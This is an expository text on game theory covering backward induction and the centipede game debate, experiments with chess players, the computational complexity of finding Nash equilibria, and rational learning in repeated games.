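Strzalecki applies limited reasoning to the email game. Each general can reason only a limited number of steps and believes that the other's limit is lower. Suppose level-0 generals always attack, and everyone above level 0 thinks there is at least a 70% chance of facing one. A general who knows that the enemy is weak then expects at least 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 from attacking, so one email is enough for both to attack. Strzalecki proves more generally that, under certain conditions on these beliefs, some finite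 number of messages is enough for generals at every level to attack. This remains true if a small share of generals can reason without limit.

The result depends on what generals believe about each other's limits and on what level-0 generals do. If each general expects the other to be exactly one level lower, as in a level-k model, the number of messages needed keeps rising by about one for every two levels. If level-0 generals never attacked, the others wouldn't either, however many messages arrived.

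## Backward induction after a surprising move

In a game played in turns, a player can see someone make a move that no rational player was supposed to make, and must then decide what to expect from that person next. The two generals don't face this problem because each chooses only once, without responding to the other's move.

### Stopping at once

Game theorists usually study this problem with the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger 2001) describes a version with two stacks of coins, worth $2 and $1. Ann can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller one, or pass both to him. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack, and Bob has the same choice. If he passes too, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack, and Ann chooses again. If she passes again, the umpire adds another $2 to the larger stack, and Bob has to take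 it.

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 1 |
| Ann passes, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both pass, then Ann stops | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At her second move, Ann would stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob would get only 3 by passing, so he would stop and take 4. That would leave Ann with 1, so she stops at her first move and takes 2. Both players would have done better if each had passed once.

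The same reasoning makes players without limits defect in every round of the 100-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so each earns 100 in total instead of 300. (Neyman's machines escape this only because they can't count to the last round.)

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a similar case, in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5 in that town. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

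In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. A price war in town 19 wouldn't keep the competitor out of town 20, so the chain would share in town 19 too. By backward induction, all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 20 × 2 = 40. But if it threatened to fight in the first 17 towns and those competitors believed it and stayed out, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but thought that trying to deter competitors was more sensible.

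### What Bob should think

In the coin game, Ann stops at once because of what she expects Bob to do if she passes. But if she does pass, Bob will have seen her make a move that, under backward induction, a rational Ann would never make.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that giving players more knowledge about each other can undermine the argument for backward induction. The argument works in the coin game if both players are rational, Bob knows that Ann is rational, and Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. Now suppose Bob also knows what Ann knows. He can then work out that she will stop at once and that he will never get to move. If he does get to move, something he thought he knew was false. Ann may be irrational, or she may be rational but doubt that he is.

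The rules of the game don't determine which explanation Bob should choose, but what he should do depends on his choice. If he thinks Ann will pass again with probability p, he earns 3 + 3p on average by passing and 4 by stopping, so he should pass if p is above 1/3. If Ann expects him to pass, her surprising first move is perfectly rational, because it lets her take $4 at her second.

Binmore raised this objection in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. Cristina Bicchieri, Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny went further, arguing that common knowledge of rationality cannot persist after such a move. Reny concluded that it can hold throughout a game only in trivial cases, where backward induction leads the players through every point at which someone could move. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related point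 about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, arguing that if one player cooperates in the first round, the other can no longer hold all the beliefs that the argument for defecting relies on.

Dekel and Gul trace the puzzle to a hidden assumption that Bob would still be certain Ann is rational if he got to move. Yet the backward induction argument uses that certainty to show that he will never get to move. They add that game theorists agree on the cause of the problem but not on what to do about it.

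### Two correct and opposite theorems

Aumann answered the critics in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality in a game where they take turns and see every move, they reach the backward induction outcome. Capretta verified the proof with the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*. Aumann did not offer the theorem as a description of real people. In a passage that Brandenburger quotes, he compared common knowledge of rationality to an ideal gas, calling it "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice".

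At a conference round table in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the opposite theorem, that it does not. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2003) explains that both theorems were correct, although the two men seemed to be using the same definitions. Both required players to be rational at every point, including points that nobody would reach.

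Halpern's example is a game in which Ann and Bob want the same thing.

| What happens | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 |
| Ann passes, Bob stops | 1 |
| Both pass, then Ann stops | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, everyone passes and gets 3. But suppose Ann stops at once, and Bob would have stopped if she had passed. It is common knowledge that Ann would pass if she reached her second move. Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on what he would believe if he had to carry it out.

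Aumann judges Bob's plan to stop by what Bob knows before the game starts. Bob knows that Ann would pass at the end, so he knows that passing would get him 3 and stopping only 1. His plan is therefore irrational, and common knowledge of rationality rules it out.

Stalnaker judges Bob's plan by what Bob would believe if Ann had actually passed. Bob expected her to stop, so her move would surprise him, and he might no longer be sure that she would pass again. If she stopped at her second move, he would get nothing, so he could reasonably stop first to secure 1. Ann knows that he would do this, so she does best to stop at once and take 2. Both players are rational at every point, and this is common knowledge, but they don't reach the backward induction outcome.

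Halpern concludes that Aumann and Stalnaker read the words "if that point were reached" differently. He also reconciles their results by showing that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction even on Stalnaker's reading, provided that a surprise can never lead players to consider possible any later behaviour they had previously ruled out. Aumann's theorem is a special case, in which players don't change their beliefs about later moves at all.

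Stalnaker's reading fits Ann's problem better because, to decide whether to pass, she needs to predict what Bob will do after seeing her pass. But on this reading, rationality alone doesn't determine what she should expect him to do. Stalnaker (1998) argues more generally in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how players revise their beliefs after a surprise.

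### Avoiding the "if"

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, tried to avoid the dispute by assuming only that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. He showed that if this is common knowledge at the start of the centipede game, the first player stops at once.

In the coin game, suppose play could get as far as Ann's second move. She would stop there, and Bob would have known this when he passed. He would have done better to stop, so play can't get that far. Suppose instead that play could get as far as Bob's move but no further. Ann would have known that he would stop, so she should have stopped first. The game must therefore end at her first move. This argument doesn't depend on what would happen after a move that nobody makes. Aumann acknowledged that it doesn't work for every game played in turns.

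The backward induction result also depends on the players having knowledge rather than certainty, since a player can be certain of something false. In Brandenburger's example, Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. He thinks his own plan makes no difference, so he might as well plan to pass. Ann is certain that he has this plan, so she passes, intending to take $4 at her second move. Each is rational and certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end.

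Ann's reasoning is odd because she relies on Bob not having thought about what to do if she passes, even though she is about to pass. Brandenburger's remedy is to give players a second theory to use if their first one fails, a third if the second fails, and so on, so that they never rule out a move completely. Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg proved that common belief in rationality then makes the first player stop at once in a centipede game of any length. But this assumption still allows Ann to stop at once in Halpern's game, where she and Bob would both prefer to go on.

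### Ways of explaining a surprise

Several theorists have looked for a way of interpreting surprising moves that would restore backward induction. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that players only need to know that everyone will be rational at later points, whatever they think about earlier moves. If Ann passes, Bob can treat it as a slip and expect her to be rational from then on. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, similarly finds that common belief in rationality before the game is not enough without a condition on beliefs about later play.

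After a surprising move, a player could also keep believing that the other is rational but revise her beliefs about the other's preferences. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, assumes that players do this and change those beliefs as little as possible.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) propose that players should keep believing in each other's rationality as long as some rational explanation fits what they have seen, which they call strong belief. If Ann passes in the coin game, Bob can explain it by supposing that she expected him to pass too and planned to take $4 next. He therefore expects her to stop at her second move, so he stops first. Ann foresees this and stops at once. In Halpern's game, Bob reasons that Ann would give up a certain 2 only if she hoped for 3. He passes, so she passes too, and they both get 3. Both games end in the backward induction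 outcome, though Bob reaches his decision by explaining Ann's past move rather than ignoring it.

These policies are all reasonable, but none of them follows from rationality itself. Treating a surprising move as a slip is harder to defend in a long game. Bob may dismiss one pass as a slip, but if Ann has passed ten times in a row, it would be strange for him to be sure that she will stop next time.

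Both of the main opponents later moved closer to each other's position. Binmore argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" has a suitable meaning. Aumann, writing with Itai Arieli in 2015, limited backward induction reasoning to "simple games", which *King of the Hill* (2016) explains as games where each player moves just once. In such a game, the others need not worry about what a player will do after a surprising move, because that player does not move again. The coin game is not simple in this sense, because Ann might move twice.

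### A small doubt

In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson asked instead what perfect reasoners would do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they slightly doubted each other from the start.

Suppose Ann and Bob play 100 rounds, and Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob is committed to tit-for-tat. As a worst case, suppose she expects him to defect in every round otherwise. She can either always defect or cooperate until he defects. If Bob always defects, she earns 1 less by starting with cooperation, because of the first round. If he plays tit-for-tat, she earns 300 by cooperating throughout, compared with 103 by always defecting. Cooperating therefore risks a loss of 1 for a possible gain of 197, so it is better if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1 in 198, or about half a percent.

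Even if Bob is an ordinary rational player, he now has a reason to behave as though he were committed to tit-for-tat. Defecting early would earn him 1 extra in that round, but it would show Ann that he wasn't committed, and they would then both defect until the end. So they cooperate until the game is nearly over. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. This holds even if neither player is committed to tit-for-tat, as long as one thinks the other might be and the other knows this.

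In two separate papers that year, the same economists applied the idea to the chain store. Suppose competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight. A competitor that enters gets 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if the chain fights, while one that stays out gets 1. So competitors stay out if they think the chance of a fight is at least one half.

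- In the last town, an ordinary chain would share the market. The competitor therefore stays out only if the chance that the chain enjoys fighting is at least 1/2.
- With two towns left, an ordinary chain might fight too. This would cost it 2, but it would gain 3 if it kept out the last competitor. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last competitor's estimate to 1/2. This makes a fight twice as likely as it would be if only a chain that enjoyed fighting would fight, so an estimate of 1/4 is enough to keep the competitor out.
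- With three towns left, 1/8 is enough, and the figure keeps halving with each extra town.

With seven towns left, the figure is 1/128, which is less than 1%. The first 14 competitors therefore stay out, and the chain earns 70 from those towns alone, compared with 40 from all 20 if everyone is certain that it is an ordinary chain.

As in the guessing game with careless players, doubts about others change what perfect reasoners do, but the result is still an equilibrium. These models' predictions depend on what players suspect. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that, in a long enough game, the right small suspicion can support almost any average payoffs that are better for both players than constant defection.

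### What people do

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the best-known centipede experiment in 1992, choosing "an environment in which we expect Nash equilibrium to perform at its worst". Two players took turns either taking the larger of two piles of money or passing, which doubled both piles. Only about 5% of the first players took the money at once. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a model like the 1982 one, in which each player suspects that the other might be an altruist who always passes.

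The low figure could mean that people fail to reason backwards, that they care about the other player's payoff, or that they reason well but expect the other player to pass. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tried to separate these explanations by studying chess players, who are used to thinking ahead. In their 2009 paper, 69% of chess players who knew they were facing another chess player stopped at once, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance.

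Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found almost the opposite in *Checkmate*. They recruited 206 players at two open tournaments in the United States and put the two players in each pair in separate rooms. In their game, the first player could stop and take $4, leaving $1 for the second. If the first player passed, the second could take $8 and leave $2, and the amounts kept doubling. If nobody stopped, the first player got $256 and the second $64.

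| Experiment | First players who stopped at once |
|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | About 5% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij, all chess players | 69% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij, grandmasters | 26 of 26 |
| Levitt and colleagues, all chess players | 3.9% |
| Levitt and colleagues, grandmasters | 0 of 16 |

Levitt and colleagues also tested the same people's ability to reason backwards. In their "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. Working this out takes ten steps of backward reasoning but no trust in the opponent's rationality, since the strategy works whatever the opponent does.

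Nearly 60% of the chess players solved this game, but none of those who played it perfectly stopped immediately in the centipede game. They passed nearly 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who showed no skill in the race. The skill was also fragile, as players' results changed considerably when they could add any number from 1 to 10, which makes the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89.

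So stopping early did not depend on a player's own ability to reason backwards, at least in this group. Passing can also be the better choice. A first player who passes gets $2 if the second player stops, but can take $16 if the second player passes. On average, this is better than taking $4 immediately if the second player passes more than one time in seven. Typical opponents pass more often than that, so a perfect reasoner who expected to face one should pass.

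Palacios-Huerta and Volij also found evidence that beliefs about the opponent matter. Chess players were less likely to stop immediately against students than against each other, and students were more likely to stop immediately against chess players than against other students. Generosity alone would not easily explain this, unless people are more generous to students than to chess players.

The contrast between the two groups of grandmasters is harder to explain because both groups were highly skilled. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player. Levitt and colleagues did not tell players who was in the other room, though the researchers thought players probably assumed it was someone from the tournament. If this small difference caused the contrast, the result would fit the 1982 models, in which a slight doubt about the opponent is enough to keep perfect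 reasoners from stopping. But neither experiment measured what the players believed about each other.

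## Whether equilibrium can be computed

The chess players who solved the race to 100 worked backwards through ten steps, but many games need far more calculation. Arthur's first reason for doubting deduction was that people's ability to reason is limited. Computers have limits too. There are questions that no program can answer, however long it runs, and others that would take even the fastest computer longer than the age of the universe.

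### Players who read each other's programs

Suppose each player is a computer program that receives the other's complete code, calculates with unlimited time and memory, and then chooses an action. Each player therefore has full information about how the other reasons. Binmore described such players in 1987 as having their way of thinking "written on" their foreheads, and Luca Anderlini developed similar ideas in 1990. Rubinstein sets out what follows from these assumptions.

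A program can find a best response by running the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each waits for the other. The theory therefore needs a default action for each player, to use when that player's program never gives an answer.

A program that always best-responds exists whenever the default actions form a Nash equilibrium. In Rowena and Colin's game, suppose the defaults are D and d. Rowena's program simulates what Colin's program does when it reads hers, then plays C if the result is c and D if it is d. If the simulation never ends, neither program finishes, so both players use their defaults, which are best responses to each other.

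In the next game the defaults are Middle and Right, and no program for Row always best-responds.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Row should play Top against Left and Bottom against Right. Column can defeat her with a program that simulates hers and does the opposite of what she needs:

- If Row's program chooses Top, Column's chooses Right, so Row gets 1 when Bottom would have earned her 2.
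- If Row's program chooses Bottom, Column's chooses Left, so Row gets 0 when Top would have earned her 3.
- If Row's program never finishes, neither does Column's. They play Middle and Right, and Row gets 0 when Bottom would have earned her 2.

Middle is never a best response, so Row can't escape by choosing it deliberately.

Ariel Rubinstein doubts that results like this support the case for bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, memory and calculating ability. The payoffs in his example give another reason for doubt. Left is always better for Column than Right, so the program that defeats Row sometimes does so at the expense of its own payoff. If Row could count on Column to be rational, she would play Top. Top and Left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it is easy to find. The example shows that no program can respond correctly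 to every conceivable opponent, which is a different problem from finding an equilibrium.

Reading each other's code can even help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. Two players who use it get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium in the choice of programs. The rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" doesn't settle what two players who use it will do, because each player's move depends on the other's. Checking for an identical program avoids this circularity because it only compares two texts.

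### Following a path to its end

In any game with finitely many players and actions, a computer with enough time can approximate an equilibrium to any desired precision. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Doubling the size then multiplies the running time by a limited factor. If the running time grows exponentially, adding a single item to the problem can double the time.

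Computer scientists usually give evidence that a problem has no efficient method by proving it NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such problems seem to owe much of their difficulty to the possibility that no solution exists. Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, so this approach can't readily be used to show that finding one is hard. Some more demanding problems, such as finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, are NP-complete.

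Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou instead used a class of problems called PPAD, which Papadimitriou had introduced in 1991, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009). A problem in PPAD is like searching a building in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room that has a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because the first room has no way in and you entered every other room on your path by its only way in. The building is finite, so your path must end. The task is to find the room where it ends, or any other room where a path starts or ends, apart from the one you started in.

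A short program calculates which rooms come just before and after any given room. If the room numbers have 100 binary digits, the building can have about 10³⁰ rooms, and walking through them at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Nobody has found a shortcut that works in every building, though one may exist. PPAD contains every problem that a computer can efficiently turn into this one.

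The search for an equilibrium is such a problem. In a game with two players and two actions each, every pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square. Nash's proof moves every such point unless it is an equilibrium. The authors' shorter article of the same name, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explains how to find a point that hardly moves:

1. Divide the square into tiny triangles, and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which it moves.
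2. Look for a triangle with all three colours. Its corners are close together but move in conflicting directions. Since nearby points must move in similar ways, these can hardly be moving at all.
3. To find this triangle, treat every side with one red and one yellow end as a door. Enter through the only door in the outer wall. (A little extra construction ensures that there is only one.) If the triangle's third corner is red or yellow, the triangle has exactly one other door, so go through it. If the third corner is blue, stop.

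Games with more actions need more dimensions, and the number of small cells then grows exponentially.

So finding an equilibrium is no harder than finding the end of a path. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is no easier either, even with only three players. They showed how to turn any such path problem into a game whose equilibria reveal where a path ends. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

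Their construction uses small groups of players whose choices carry out arithmetic in equilibrium. Suppose two players choose "go" with probabilities X and Y, and a third chooses "go" with probability Z. A fourth player, the mediator, earns X × Y by choosing "stop" and Z by choosing "go". The third player wants to do the opposite of the mediator. If Z were greater than X × Y, the mediator would go, so the third player would stop and Z would be 0, a contradiction. If Z were less than X × Y, the mediator would stop, so the third player would go and Z would be 1, also a contradiction. In equilibrium, therefore, Z must equal X × Y. By linking many such groups, they built a large game whose players carry out a whole computation in equilibrium. They then replaced these players with just three, each of whom acts on behalf of many of the original players.

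A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in two-player games, where researchers had conjectured it was easy. With Shang-Hua Teng, they extended the result to less precise approximations of equilibrium.

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, and they might be easy even if NP-complete problems are not. The main evidence that they are hard is that researchers have spent decades looking for efficient methods without success. There is also evidence from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that connect PPAD to cryptography, including one from 2022 that bases the hardness of PPAD on two problems from cryptography, learning with errors and iterated squaring.

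### Games that are easy to solve

If two players have exactly opposed interests, a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear conditions. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. His average payoff is 150p − 50 if Holmes gets off at Dover and 100 − 100p if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. He wants to maximize the smaller of these, which he does by choosing p = 0.6. Both expressions are linear in p, and Moriarty can solve his problem without working out what Holmes will do.

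A correlated equilibrium is also easy to compute, even if the players' interests are not opposed. In the game of chicken, suppose a referee picks an outcome at random and tells each player only her own move. Let *a* be the probability that both players yield, *b* that only Row yields, *c* that only Column yields and *d* that neither does. When Row is told to yield, obeying contributes 6*a* + 2*b* to her average payoff and pushing on would contribute 7*a*, so she obeys if 2*b* ≥ *a*. When she is told to push on, she obeys if *c* ≥ 2*d*. Column's conditions are 2*c* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ 2*d*. All four conditions are linear, so linear programming can find probabilities that satisfy them.

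Suppose two players have two actions each, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities of the four outcomes, read row by row from the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium, unlike a correlated equilibrium, requires the players to choose independently, so *a* × *d* must equal *b* × *c*. This condition multiplies unknown numbers together, so linear programming no longer applies. Efficiency here is measured relative to the size of the payoff table, which can itself be a problem, since a game with 30 players and two actions each has a table of about 32 billion numbers.

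### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

Players might be content with an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Researchers usually scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 means no player can gain more than a tenth of that range.

Some approximate equilibria are very easy to compute. Assume payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Row picks any action, Column picks a best response to it, and Row picks a best response to Column's action. If Row then plays each of her two actions half the time and Column sticks with his, neither can gain more than 0.5 on average by switching. This is because Row's second action is a best response to Column's action, which is itself a best response to Row's first.

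*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best efficient method for two players guarantees an error of at most about 0.31. If payoffs run from $0 to $100, a player could still be giving up about $31. For three players the best guarantee is about 0.5, and as the number of players grows it approaches 1, which is no guarantee at all.

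In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method that lets the user choose the permitted error. If each player in an equilibrium replaces their mix of actions with a short list drawn at random from it, and plays each entry on the list equally often, the result is probably close to an equilibrium. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of actions, divided by the square of the permitted error. A computer can therefore find an approximate equilibrium without knowing an exact one, by checking every possible pair of short lists.

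For a fixed error, this takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows slowly with the size of the game. The table roughly compares quasi-polynomial, polynomial and exponential time, ignoring constants.

| Actions per player (n) | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,024 | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰⁸ |

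Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) summarizes his 2016 proof that, if a hypothesis about PPAD is true, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game much faster than the 2003 method for some fixed error. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that the method remains close to the best possible as the permitted error shrinks. Besides the PPAD hypothesis, his proof needed a second conjecture, which OpenAI has proved, according to Deng and colleagues.

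Deng and colleagues proved that, under the same hypothesis about PPAD, even very loose approximations are hard to compute in games with enough players. No efficient method can always find an outcome in which at least a tenth of the players cannot gain more than 0.9 by switching strategies.

An approximate equilibrium can also be very different from an exact one. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who use tit-for-tat could each add only 1 to their total of 300 by switching to another strategy. They are very nearly in equilibrium and cooperate in every round, whereas in every exact equilibrium the players always defect. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) has a similar example with many players. So the ease of finding an approximation may not help an economist predict what people will do.

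Another weaker requirement is that no player chooses their worst response. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *The computational intractability of not worst-responding*, call this arguably the weakest meaningful standard of rationality. They study pure strategies, in which players don't randomize, so an outcome that meets the standard may not exist. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The difficulty must come from games with many players and a compact description, since a computer can easily check every entry of a payoff table written out in full.

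Ahunbay and colleagues also consider potential games, in which any change that benefits the player who makes it also raises a single overall score. Players who keep improving must eventually stop, so there is always an outcome in which no player uses a worst response. Finding one is still as hard as any local search problem, in which a solution is improved step by step until no step improves it further.

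### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Aviad Rubinstein's result depends on a hypothesis related to the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers refuted in October 2026. The original hypothesis, from 1999, was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving up to three variables, can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0.

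OpenAI and Anthropic each released a faster method. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. He adds that the consequences researchers drew from the hypothesis could still be true.

The PPAD version of the hypothesis states that finding the end of a path in the building of rooms takes time exponential in n, the length of the program that describes the building, though the exponent may be smaller than n by logarithmic factors. The new methods for 3-SAT reduce the exponent only by such factors, so Deng and colleagues conclude that they do not directly contradict the PPAD version. The hypothesis therefore still supports Aviad Rubinstein's lower bound.

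Some papers, including *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026), state the PPAD hypothesis without this allowance. That stricter version is now known to be false. A 3-SAT problem can express the condition that a room is the end of a path, with a number of variables proportional to the program's length, so the new methods can find such a room faster than the stricter version allows. This matters little, because Aviad Rubinstein's result relies only on the looser version.

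Some related results did depend on the original hypothesis, including a 2015 lower bound on the time needed to approximate the *best* equilibrium of a game. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results of this general kind still hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990, which the new methods don't contradict. PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on any of these hypotheses, because it compares the difficulty of problems without assuming how long any of them takes to solve.

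### Laptops and markets

Daskalakis and colleagues think these results seriously weaken Nash equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour. As they put it, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." A computer can in principle simulate a market, so if trading led people quickly to equilibrium in every game, simulating the trading would be an efficient way to find equilibria. Aviad Rubinstein adds that if a program designed for the task fails, people separately pursuing their own interests are even less likely to succeed.

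This argument also applies to the claim that players don't need to reason because experience or selection leads them to equilibrium. A computer can simulate learning and selection, so they can't reach equilibrium quickly in every game if no efficient method for finding it exists.

But the proofs are about the worst case. They suggest that no method is fast for *every* game, and the hard games they construct are elaborately designed to carry out arithmetic. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds equilibria of two-player games by following a path, can take exponential time, but Daskalakis and colleagues say that it appears to be efficient in practice. Many of the games economists study have a structure that makes them easier, or have only a few players and actions, like the game with Up and Down, which took two short equations to solve.

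El Farol also has a structure that makes equilibrium easier to compute. Each person cares how many others go but not who they are, and computer scientists call such games anonymous. For a broad class of them, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* reports an efficient method for getting within any fixed error of equilibrium. Working out that exactly 59 people should go is even easier, so the difficulty in Arthur's own example is not computational.

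Defenders can therefore answer the objection for a particular game by showing that its equilibrium is easy to find, but they can't answer it for all games at once. If a market with thousands of different participants is a finite game, Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the participants to find it.

Arthur's examples of checkers, chess and Go are difficult for another reason, which is the size of the table needed to describe them. The two players' interests are exactly opposed, so linear programming could solve each game if someone wrote it out as a table. But the table would need a separate line for every complete plan, and each plan must include a reply to every position that might come up.

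In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a proof, begun in 1989, that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until they reached those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they needed to examine only a small fraction of them.

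Arthur had written that checkers was too complex for perfect deduction only 13 years before computers solved it. He was right about people, who still can't work out perfect play at the board, but computers turned out to be capable of more. Knowing the solution also doesn't tell a player how best to play against someone who makes mistakes. A program that only identified which moves keep the draw would have no basis for choosing among them, so it might draw with a beginner whom an ordinary club player would beat.

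## Whether repeated play leads to equilibrium

Even if an equilibrium is hard to compute, people who play the same game many times might reach it without computing it. In his population interpretation of equilibrium, Nash assumed that behaviour would settle down but didn't show how. Later theorists have asked what happens to players who start out of equilibrium and learn as they go. Some assume that players reason perfectly about what they see, and others that players follow a simple rule.

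### Rational learning

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, which are plans for the whole repeated game and can respond to anything that has happened so far. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff.

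Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other, and come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

Suppose Bob shows heads in every round of a game. Ann starts out thinking there is a 99% chance that he tosses a fair coin each time and a 1% chance that he always shows heads. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After seven heads Ann thinks this 56% likely, and after fourteen heads over 99% likely. If she had started out thinking it had zero probability, no number of heads would have changed her mind.

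The theorem is about equilibria of the repeated game, which can differ from those of a single round. For example, patient players in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma may learn to cooperate. The theorem also requires the game to be endless. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang) showed that the same condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium in long but finite games.

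### Beliefs that leave out the opponent's strategy

A grain of truth is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because no beliefs can prepare a player for every possible strategy. Whatever method Ann uses to forecast Bob's next move, he could have a strategy that shows heads whenever her forecast gives heads a probability of half or less, and tails otherwise. Her forecast would then give his actual move a probability of half or less in every round. So she can learn to predict only some strategies, and Bob has to be using one of them.

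*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows why this is hard to arrange. In one example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and Ann wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Each thinks the other is doing one of three things: always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin every round.

Ann's best plan is to see what Bob shows first and then show the same in every later round. Bob's best plan is to keep showing the opposite of what Ann showed first. Neither player's best plan is among the three that the other player considers possible.

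If both start with heads, Ann keeps showing heads and Bob switches to tails, so he wins every round from the second onwards. After the second round, Ann has seen both a head and a tail from Bob. This rules out the two constant strategies, so she is certain that he is tossing a coin. She then expects heads to do as well as tails and has no reason to change, however many tails she sees in a row.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't help. Suppose the list of simple strategies Ann thinks Bob might use matches his list for her. Then for each definite strategy on one list, the other list includes a strategy that beats it every time. A player who could learn to predict the strategy that beats hers would stop following her own. Her best response must therefore be more complicated than any strategy on the list. A list that included every such response would be too large for anyone to learn.

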